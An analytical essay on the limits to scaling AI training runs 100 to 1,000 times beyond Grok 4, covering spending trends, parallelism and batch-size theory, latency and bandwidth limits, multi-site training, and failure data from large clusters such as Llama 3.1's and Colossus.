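Lead times are a bigger obstacle to building more capacity than to improving chips. A new generation of accelerators takes about as long to design whether customers buy a hundred thousand or ten million, and an operator can install it in a building already under construction. If chips don't improve, each increase in compute moves a developer much further down the table, to higher power, cost and construction time. Nothing in the table rules out a training run 100 or 1,000 times larger on fixed chips, but a thousandfold increase would need several rounds of investment, and the last would be the slowest.

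### When spending stops growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) makes an argument about money, starting from the growth of training systems between 2022 and 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s, with a combined 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits. Nesov expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

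Most of this growth came from bigger budgets. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated the cost of Abilene's computing systems at $22–28 billion, which means costs grew about 2.35 times a year. At that rate, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion probably impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then.

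Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chip price-performance improves, about 1.4 times a year. Nesov calculated that training systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4 times a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years, or until about 2050.

The outlook is less bleak when growth is measured from Grok 4. Nesov's $140 billion system of 2028 could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, exactly the hundredfold target. Growth would then slow to 1.4 times a year, so a further tenfold increase would take just under seven years and the thousandfold run would follow around 2035.

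The 2028 system also relies on better chips. It would have 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, which would cost $675 billion with H100s at Nesov's figure of $45,000 each, including everything around them. Blackwell chips provide 2.5 times as much computation for about $55,000 each, which would reduce the cost to $330 billion. To bring it down to $140 billion, the chips of 2028 would have to offer well over twice as much computation per dollar as Blackwell. That is slightly more than the gain from two years of improvement at 1.4 times a year.

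Under this argument, capacity expansion would not contribute to growth in training compute after 2028. If a developer's budget stayed flat and chips did not improve, it would buy the same number of chips for each new system, and training compute would stop growing unless prices fell.

A commenter on the post pointed out that prices could fall, because Nvidia's profit margin makes up a large part of the cost of a data center and competition might remove most of it. Nesov replied with an extreme case in which 90% of the server's price is profit. An H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, of which the server accounts for roughly $34,000, so eliminating that profit would reduce the total by about 62%. The same budget would then buy about 2.6 times as many chips, saving 2.8 of the 22.5 years. But the margin can be eliminated only once, and Google, which designs its own TPUs, already avoids some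 of it.

Another commenter estimated growth from supply, multiplying the growth in chip production by the improvement per unit of silicon. If production grew 1.3 times a year and chips improved 1.2 times a year, compute would grow 1.56 times a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nesov didn't think the total supply of wafers would determine the size of a system already limited by cost. Supply is the better guide in a boom, when buyers will pay for everything factories can make, but Nesov was considering a case in which funding limits growth before supply does.

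The most important reply is that companies' revenue grows even without an AI boom. The largest telecom projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest cloud companies could spend about $80 billion a year. By analogy, Nesov assumed that the largest AI companies could spend three times as much a year by mid-century and put two years' spending into one system. Such a system would cost $840 billion, and the 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045 instead of 2050. Buying more chips provides those few extra years of progress, but the other 17 or so still have to come from better price-performance.

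### Spending in 2026

Budgets have grown quickly since Nesov wrote. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centers and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

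Analysts expect this spending to level off almost immediately. Vanguard reports a consensus of about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion for each year from 2028 to 2030. This is close to Nesov's premise, but the plateau comes slightly earlier. However, analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus for 2026 rose by about half, from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Their flat forecast for 2028 to 2030 is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

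A better reason to expect a slowdown is that the cloud companies' capital spending is on track to exceed their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI found that since the release of GPT-4, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the period used to fit the trends moves that date by about one quarter either way.

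Oracle had already crossed the threshold when Epoch AI did the analysis, while Microsoft was on course to reach it only in late 2028. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in the year to March, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

A company that crosses the line can keep building by borrowing or selling shares. FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, new equity and large leases, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity. All five remain profitable, but spending that depends on lenders and shareholders can stop faster than spending funded by a company's own earnings.

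The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck in the buildout. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes the opposite for the near term, based on Anthropic's case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Outside investors have since committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of TPU systems and about $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity.

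Most of that money came with a guarantee. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data center loans. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for TPUs without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. So lenders will take some direct risk on an AI company, but most of the money so far has depended on suppliers that profit from the sale. The partners hope to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028, for several developers. If the guarantors came under financial strain, this funding could shrink just when the cloud companies needed it.

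The AI companies' own spending has grown even faster than the cloud companies'. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also estimates that spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. The lead-time argument was based on growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI and a prediction that this growth would slow, but it has sped up.

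Nesov's $140 billion system now looks affordable. On a five-year lease like the one for Anthropic's TPUs, it would cost $28 billion a year before interest, less than Anthropic already spends on compute, although that spending also pays for serving customers. The $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's current compute spending. Even that is no longer absurd, given that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. But building it would take around two-thirds of what analysts expect all the large cloud companies to invest in 2030.

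The next table shows how long reaching each target takes at different rates of spending growth, assuming a single run always gets the same share of the budget. The column with better chips uses Nesov's figure of 1.4 times a year.

| Growth in spending | 100×, fixed chips | 100×, better chips | 1,000×, fixed chips | 1,000×, better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35× a year (Nesov's trend for training systems) | 5.4 years | 3.9 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
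| 1.7× (cloud companies' capital spending) | 8.7 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.23× (their operating cash flow) | 22 | 8.5 | 33 | 12.7 |
| No growth | never | 13.7 | never | 20.5 |

Better chips matter more when spending grows slowly. They bring the hundredfold training run forward by a year and a half on the fastest spending trend, and by almost 14 years if spending grows at the same rate as cash flow. The two fast trends can't last long enough for a thousandfold increase if chips don't improve. At 70% growth a year, the cloud companies would be investing about $6.5 trillion a year by 2030, and their spending would have to keep growing at that rate until almost 2040. In May 2026, when AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thought that a large acceleration in chip production would already require dramatic economic changes.

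## Theory of how many chips can work on one training run

A developer with enough chips, power and money still has to make the chips work together on the same model. The figure of 145 million H100-equivalents for a run 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's is calculated with utilization fixed at 40%, regardless of the number of chips. In theory, utilization should fall as chips are added, because chips training the same model have to exchange data, and this takes up more of their time as each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks.

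Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model's layers in order. They then work back through the layers to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). Chips can share the work within a step, but the steps must run one after another because each uses the parameters updated in the previous step.

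### Ways to divide the work

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide a training step among chips. Large runs combine them.

The simplest way to split a training run across chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of each step. To do this, each copy receives about two numbers per parameter, regardless of the batch size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so each copy would receive about 3.2 trillion numbers per step.

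Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across chips. The chips have to combine partial results in every layer during the forward and backward passes, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server, where links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the layers. It sends the least data, but the later chips are idle until the first results reach them. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With *p* stages and *m* pieces, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *m*). With 16 stages, chips are idle 48% of the time if there are 16 pieces and 9% if there are 160. Newer schedules can remove the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages.

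Expert parallelism works only for sparse models, in which each token passes through a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's intermediate results are sent to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that large clusters do best when they expand several of these methods at once. Even then, for a given model and batch, total network traffic grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of chips. With 16 times as many chips, total traffic doubles, so each chip does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but handles an eighth of the traffic. This slows training little as long as chips can send data while they calculate. Once the traffic takes longer than the arithmetic, 16 times as many chips train the model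 only 8 times as fast, and doubling the number of chips makes training about 1.7 times as fast.

Dividing the work too finely also slows each chip, because its memory can't supply data fast enough. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each byte many times. That requires multiplying blocks of numbers at least about 900 on a side, and in a large enough cluster each chip's block is smaller than that.

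### The critical batch size

The easiest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch and give each new group of chips its own part. Glenn Lockwood, who used to work on Microsoft's training clusters, gives the example of a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs and three days on 100,000 (Lockwood, 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*).

This works only while a larger batch makes each step proportionally more useful. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate, and more data improves it. Once the estimate is precise, further data is mostly redundant. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use this formula for the cost:

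**D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)**

Here *D* is the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality with batch size *B*, and *D_min* is the fewest tokens that could reach that quality. *B_crit* is the critical batch size, at which training takes twice the minimum data. The number of steps is *D* / *B*.

If a developer raises the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size and uses ten times as many chips, the run needs 1.8 times as much data and finishes only 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in batch size would multiply the data needed by 5.5 and cut the number of steps by a factor of only 1.8.

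How far training can scale therefore depends on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, based on an older theory that ties it to model quality. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. If data and model size grow in proportion, that is about the fourth root of compute. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that the growth comes mostly from more data.

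*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) gives less reason to expect sustained growth within a single run. In models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off. Developers can still use the early rise by starting with small batches and enlarging them. This method trained the 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps.

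### The shortest possible run

Since steps can't overlap, a run has a minimum length:

**minimum time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × minimum delay per layer**

Latency is the delay from starting each calculation on a chip and sending the result to other chips, and adding chips doesn't remove it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at 9 microseconds (µs) for each of four successive operations per layer, or 36 µs per layer. Epoch AI estimated 400 µs per layer for a cluster of 300 million H100s, where messages have to cross many servers.

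DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took roughly 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. If each batch has 60 million tokens, a figure Epoch AI takes from speculation about GPT-4, training takes about 533,000 steps. At 36 µs per layer, each step lasts at least 2.2 milliseconds, so the whole run could in theory finish in 20 minutes. At 400 µs per layer, it would take 3.6 hours, so latency is far from limiting a model of this size.

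The next table scales the same model up to the two targets. Parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power 0.27, a relationship that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to earlier models.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 times Grok 4 | 1,000 times Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32 trillion | 2,300 trillion | 7,400 trillion |
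| Layers | 61 | 194 | 265 |
| Steps, with 60-million-token batches | 0.5 million | 39 million | 123 million |
| Minimum time at 36 µs per layer | 20 minutes | 3 days | 14 days |
| Minimum time at 400 µs per layer | 3.6 hours | 35 days | 151 days |
| The same, if the batch grows as Bergsma and colleagues found | 3.6 hours | 5 days | 12 days |

With the longer delay and a fixed batch, no number of chips could finish the thousandfold run in 100 days. If the batch grows with the data, to about 730 million tokens, the delays would total well under 100 days.

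### Where utilization begins to fall

As training runs grow, bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, becomes a limit well before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated runs of different sizes and searched for the best way to divide each one across chips. They assumed a three-month run with 20 tokens of data per parameter and no chip failures. The chips were H100s, in servers of eight joined by InfiniBand, a common data center network. They set the limit at the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

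For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, that point is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the paper's summary rounds to 10²⁸. For sparse models it is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In 2024 the paper described 10²⁸ FLOP as about 100 times the largest training run at the time, but it is only 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

| Limit | FLOP | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization falls, dense model | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40× |
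| Utilization falls, sparse model | 7 × 10²⁸ | 140× |
| The same, dense, with links between servers as fast as those inside | 4 × 10²⁹ | 800× |
| The same, sparse, with those links | 7 × 10²⁹ | 1,400× |
| Latency makes a larger run impossible | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000× |

The hundredfold run, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, falls between the first two rows. A sparse model could just reach it on H100s and ordinary links with no serious loss. The thousandfold run is seven times the sparse limit and 25 times the dense one, but far below the point where latency rules out larger runs.

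A training run can go past the limit, but it needs extra chips to do so. Each doubling of the cluster still makes the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, and larger runs train larger models, which provide more work to divide among the chips. Together, these relationships imply that the thousandfold run would need roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as many chips as under perfect scaling if the model is sparse, and 1.7 to 2.2 times as many if it is dense. At worst, the 145 million H100-equivalents would become about 320 million, and power and cost would rise in proportion. This is a serious expense, but the increase is smaller than the uncertainty about which run to use as the baseline.

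### What moves the limit

In the paper's simplified formula, the limit on efficient training is proportional to

**(batch size × duration ÷ layers)².**

The square arises because anything that lets more chips work together also allows a larger model, which can use even more chips.

Duration is the easiest of the three to change. Extending the run from three months to nine would raise the limit ninefold, to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a sparse model, slightly above the thousandfold target. A longer run both reduces the number of chips needed and makes it easier to keep them busy.

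Batch size matters more, and nobody knows how large it can get. The baseline assumption gives a batch of about 45 million tokens for a dense run 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's. A formula from Zhang and colleagues, quoted by Bergsma and colleagues, gives about 290 million, more than six times as many. That would raise the dense limit about 40-fold, to 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and put the thousandfold run within it. But Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with 302 million parameters, and this example applies it to one with 65 trillion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried an even faster growth rate for batch size, published by DeepSeek in 2024, which raised the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered that rather optimistic.

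The third possibility is a flatter model, with fewer and wider layers. Halving the number of layers would raise the limit fourfold. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality, but this doesn't show that a model trained with half the layers from the start would be as good.

Better memory and links would raise this limit, but faster arithmetic alone would not. If arithmetic speed doubles while memory and links stay the same, the simplified formula gives a limit 16 times lower, because the chips spend more of their time waiting. Doubling the speed of the links raises the limit 16-fold. This explains why the older A100, with about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but half its network bandwidth, has the higher limit in the simulations: 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 2 × 10²⁹ for sparse ones.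 A cluster of faster chips would finish no later than one with the same number of slower chips, but more of the computing capacity the developer paid for would go unused.

### Epoch AI's latency wall

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that latency would cap training runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. The figure to compare with this range is Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's absolute limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, not the 10²⁸ FLOP at which limited bandwidth reduces efficiency.

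The two estimates are close, although their assumptions differ more. Epoch AI allows nine months instead of three and, in its simplest version, a batch of 60 million tokens instead of 4 million. Together, these would let a run process 45 times as much data if the number of layers and the delay per layer were the same. But Epoch AI's delay per layer is 11 times as long, and its result implies a model with about 700 layers instead of 100. The net factor is 45 ÷ (11 × 7) ≈ 0.6. Squaring it turns 2 × 10³¹ into 7 × 10³⁰, Epoch AI's figure for that case. Letting the batch grow with the model gives the published range, whose lower end is still six times the thousandfold target.

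### Training across several sites

A developer who can't put enough chips on one campus has to connect several campuses. Distance alone is a minor problem. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of fiber joining the major American data centers. Synchronizing around it takes at least 110 milliseconds, which allows up to 240 million steps in 300 days. With 60-million-token batches, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

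Bandwidth is the harder part, because every site has to exchange gradients for the entire model at every step. A 2024 data center switch carried 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps). At that speed, synchronizing a model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits takes 5 seconds, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same method, the hundredfold run would need about 90 Tbps between neighboring sites if it lasted 300 days, and 280 Tbps if it lasted 100. The thousandfold run would need 940 Tbps over 300 days or 3,500 Tbps over 100, the capacity of roughly 18 or 70 such switches.

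Epoch AI thought that 8 to 32 switches per pair of sites was achievable and expected better switches to bring total bandwidth to between 4,000 and 20,000 Tbps by 2030. Extra fiber is cheap next to a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Microsoft plans to use its Fairwater sites for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions," according to a statement quoted by Lockwood.

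Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change in its parameters. If sites synchronize every 50 steps, they exchange a fiftieth as much data. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a variant to train a 107-billion-parameter model over a connection of only 1 gigabit per second, 357 times faster than with ordinary synchronization.

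The shared changes don't have to be precise, either. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found in simulations that sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the rate of updates over a 1,000 km link. Training also tolerated a connection that was down for 2% of the synchronizations. Both results come from a model with only 22,000 parameters.

The most relevant test for very large clusters is *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which splits the chips into groups that train without waiting for one another. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, averages them with more weight on groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back. This takes about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A 100-day run with 1,000 times the compute would then need 35 Tbps instead of 3,500, which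 is less than one 2024 switch carries.

The method also handles chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left out. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds, and in ordinary training each failure interrupts all the other chips. In the simulations, ordinary training on a cluster that size spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. At 2.4 million chips the share fell to 40%, so doubling the cluster increased useful work by only 38%. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the share was 88% at 1.2 million chips and 80% at 2.4 million.

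As a rule of thumb, a run split into *M* groups loses no more time than a single group with *M* times fewer chips. To keep the 88% that a single group of 150,000 chips achieves, the hundredfold run on 14.5 million H100s would need about 100 groups, and the thousandfold run about 1,000. Douillard and colleagues ran most of their quality tests with eight groups. They used thousands of real chips to simulate the failures of a million, and models of up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as those trained the ordinary way.

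It is unclear whether model quality would hold up with hundreds of groups and trillions of parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that DiLoCo-type methods compare better with ordinary training as models grow. But *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most tests measure how well a model predicts text, and few measure how well it does practical tasks after further training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that standard DiLoCo can become unstable when synchronizations fail. More groups also process more data in parallel, so the critical batch size is still a limit even if the groups communicate less often.

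### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Many copies of the model attempt problems independently, software scores the attempts, and a training system uses the scores to update the parameters. The copies need to send back little more than text and scores, perhaps a few hundred kilobytes for an attempt of 50,000 tokens. They also need to receive updated parameters from time to time. Sending the parameters of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 8 bits each, takes about 13 seconds over a 1 Tbps link, and one transmission can serve every copy at a site.

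The chips that generate attempts can therefore be in many data centers, and only the chips that update the model need very fast links between them. The data-movement limit matters less when a larger share of a run's compute goes into generating attempts. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older cluster while its largest one was training a much bigger model. The evidence is circumstantial (release dates, and Microsoft not mentioning a second giant machine), and it doesn't show how far the method could scale.

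DeepSeek divided the work further for its V4 models by training separate specialist models in different subjects, partly by reinforcement learning, and then combining their skills in a single model. The specialist models do not need to exchange anything while they train.

Even when attempts are independent, the updates still have to happen one after another. An attempt of 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes 1,000 seconds, so if every update waits for a new round of attempts, a 100-day run has time for about 8,600 rounds. To reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, each round would have to use more than half as much compute as the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a single update could hardly make good use of so many attempts. Developers can overlap the rounds by letting copies of the model keep generating attempts with slightly outdated parameters while the training system computes updates. The model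 then learns from attempts that it might no longer make, and these become less useful the further the copies fall behind.

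## Evidence from large clusters in operation

In theory, utilization falls as a cluster grows. The most detailed published measurements of how far it falls in practice come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilization at two cluster sizes and groups the unexpected interruptions during 54 days of the run by cause.

### Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips

Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s in a single building.

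| Stage of training | H100s | FLOP/s per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter texts, smaller cluster | 8,192 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 43% |
| Shorter texts, full cluster | 16,384 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 41% |
| Long documents | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 38% |

Doubling the number of chips made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributes the shortfall from a twofold speedup to keeping the batch size at 16 million tokens, which gave each group of chips half as much data to process in each step.

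The hundredfold run would need 14.5 million H100s, almost ten more doublings. If each doubling lowered utilization by as much as this one did, utilization would fall to about 20% and the run would need at least twice as many chips. This is a crude extrapolation from two points. It overstates the drop because larger runs can use larger batches, but understates it by leaving out the point at which links between servers become the limit.

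Google's earlier PaLM model reached 46.2% on 6,144 TPUs in two linked groups, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). PaLM and Llama were trained on different chips, so the gap between them can't be attributed to cluster size alone.

Llama's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of those stops. Of the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. A GPU that was slow but hadn't failed could also hold up thousands of others.

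Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so it lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average. Engineers had to do significant repairs by hand only three times. *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates that a breakdown every three hours should reduce utilization by 19%, even if the developer saves the model every half hour. Meta lost about half that, after shortening its restarts and automating most of the diagnosis.

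The cluster also strained its power supply. When all the GPUs paused or resumed together, their electricity use changed by tens of megawatts at once. A hundredfold run drawing 23 GW would cause swings of gigawatts unless its parts paused at different times.

### At 100,000 chips

Meta has since trained on roughly 100,000 GPUs, and failures took up far more of the time. With ordinary synchronous training, only 44% of the time went to useful work, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Each failure stalled the cluster for about 10 minutes.

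With the paper's remedy, a failed GPU takes offline only the group of GPUs that shares its copy of the model, and the other groups keep training until that group can catch up. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%, without meaningfully reducing the model's accuracy.

If 10-minute stalls take up 56% of the time, a failure must occur about every 18 minutes. Llama's cluster had one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have one every 30 minutes. Failures therefore seem to have grown somewhat faster than the number of chips, though the 100,000 figure is only an order of magnitude. The Decoupled DiLoCo simulations used a rate of one failure per chip per year, which is three to six times the rates on these clusters and so probably too pessimistic.

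A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 6 times as many chips as Llama's. If each chip ran at the same speed between failures, the larger cluster did only 3 times as much useful work with the old method and 5.4 times as much with the new one. Llama's utilization, counting lost time, was about 37%, so on the same assumption the larger cluster's would have been 18% with the old method and 33% with the new one. At 33%, the hundredfold run would need 17.7 million H100s instead of 14.5 million.

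This method alone would not maintain 80% useful time on 14.5 million chips. At Meta's failure rates, one of those chips would fail every 7 to 13 seconds. If each failure stalled the run for three minutes, even a cluster of around 600,000 chips would spend all its time stalled. A much larger run would need either far shorter stalls or groups of chips that never wait for one another. Faster chips would also help if they were at least as reliable as current ones, because a run would need fewer of them and so have fewer failures.

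Comparable logs for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, both much larger runs than Llama 3.1, are not public. Meta disclosed its 44% in a paper about the remedy, and a developer with a bad result and no remedy has little reason to publish. A developer with a very good method has a commercial reason to keep it secret. The published results could be better or worse than is typical for the industry. They also cover only about a twelvefold range, from 8,192 to 100,000 chips, and the hundredfold run on H100s would need 145 times as many chips as the top of that range.

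### The largest single sites

Developers have installed chips much faster than they have published results from them. The table shows how the record for computing power at one site has risen, according to Epoch AI's data. The last row is the more recent estimate for Colossus 2.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
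| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The record grew almost 15-fold in 26 months, in line with the seven-month doubling time.

The first doubling came entirely from more chips, because xAI added H100s and H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. Later growth came from both more chips and newer designs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If Colossus 2 held only those chips, it would have about 590,000 of them, 5.9 times as many as Colossus 1 had at the start. On a logarithmic scale, more chips would then account for two-thirds of the growth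 and faster chips for one-third.

The split is different if we count dies instead of GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU has two computing dies, so 590,000 of these GPUs contain about 12 times as many dies as 100,000 H100s. By this count, more than 90% of the growth would come from using more silicon.

A record-sized site isn't necessarily one training cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one site if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Owners also rent out their chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Colossus 2 to put xAI ahead of its rivals in single-cluster training capacity. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, and Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI sells $26 billion of GPU capacity a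 year to Anthropic and Google.

Large clusters in operation are good evidence that companies can buy, house and power over a million H100-equivalents in one place, but weak evidence that anyone can train one model on all of them.

### Clusters spread over several campuses

Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is the best-described attempt to join separate campuses. Kan and colleagues count 27 data centers on six campuses. Five are within 6 km of one another, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Meta chose this layout because supplying and cooling hundreds of megawatts in one place is difficult.

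Prometheus's central hub should carry about 22,000 terabits per second (Tbps) across the cluster, an average of 3,700 Tbps per campus. If that total counts traffic in both directions, each campus has about half as much each way. By Epoch AI's method, a 100-day training run would need 280 Tbps between neighboring sites for a hundredfold increase in compute and 3,500 Tbps for a thousandfold increase. Prometheus should therefore have ample bandwidth for the hundredfold run and at least about half of what the thousandfold run needs, but it has far too few chips for either.

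Distance also adds delay. Messages take 1 to 10 microseconds within one part of the network and at least 500 microseconds to reach a site 100 km away. Kan and colleagues conclude that this delay forces Meta to train asynchronously across campuses, so some chips continue without waiting for others. They expect pretraining to stay synchronous within one region, while reinforcement learning can spread around the world.

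Delay alone doesn't seem to justify that conclusion for pretraining. A step of Llama 3.1's training took about six seconds, so a half-millisecond delay once per step would hardly matter. The delay would matter if Meta split individual layers between campuses. Failures and congestion may be better reasons to let distant campuses work independently. Meta plans to connect campuses up to 2,000 km apart, which should be a harder test.

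### Huawei's answer to weaker chips

China's situation is close to a natural experiment. US export controls limit its access to the best accelerators and to the machines and memory needed to make them, so Chinese companies have had to get more out of weaker chips.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C processors in 16 racks. Copper cables link the chips within a rack and optical cables link the racks, so all 384 form one scale-up domain, a group of chips connected by very fast links. Nvidia's closest equivalent, the NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. The comparison below takes link speeds from Epoch AI and uses Cottier and Bye's estimate that a 910C equals 0.76 H100s.

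| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents | 292 | 180 |
| Approximate 16-bit speed | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Link speed per accelerator | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Combined link speed | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s |
| Estimated power | 520–610 kW | about 150 kW |

Whole-site estimates suggest that two Chinese data centers using mainly the 910C need 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs about 0.84.

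Huawei's CloudMatrix does 1.6 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's NVL72, with 5.3 times as many chips and roughly four times the power. It shows that more chips can make up for weaker ones, but adding chips wasn't enough, because joining 384 accelerators required new optical links. The CloudMatrix has about 1.5 times as much link bandwidth per unit of arithmetic as the NVL72, so slow links shouldn't leave its chips idle more often.

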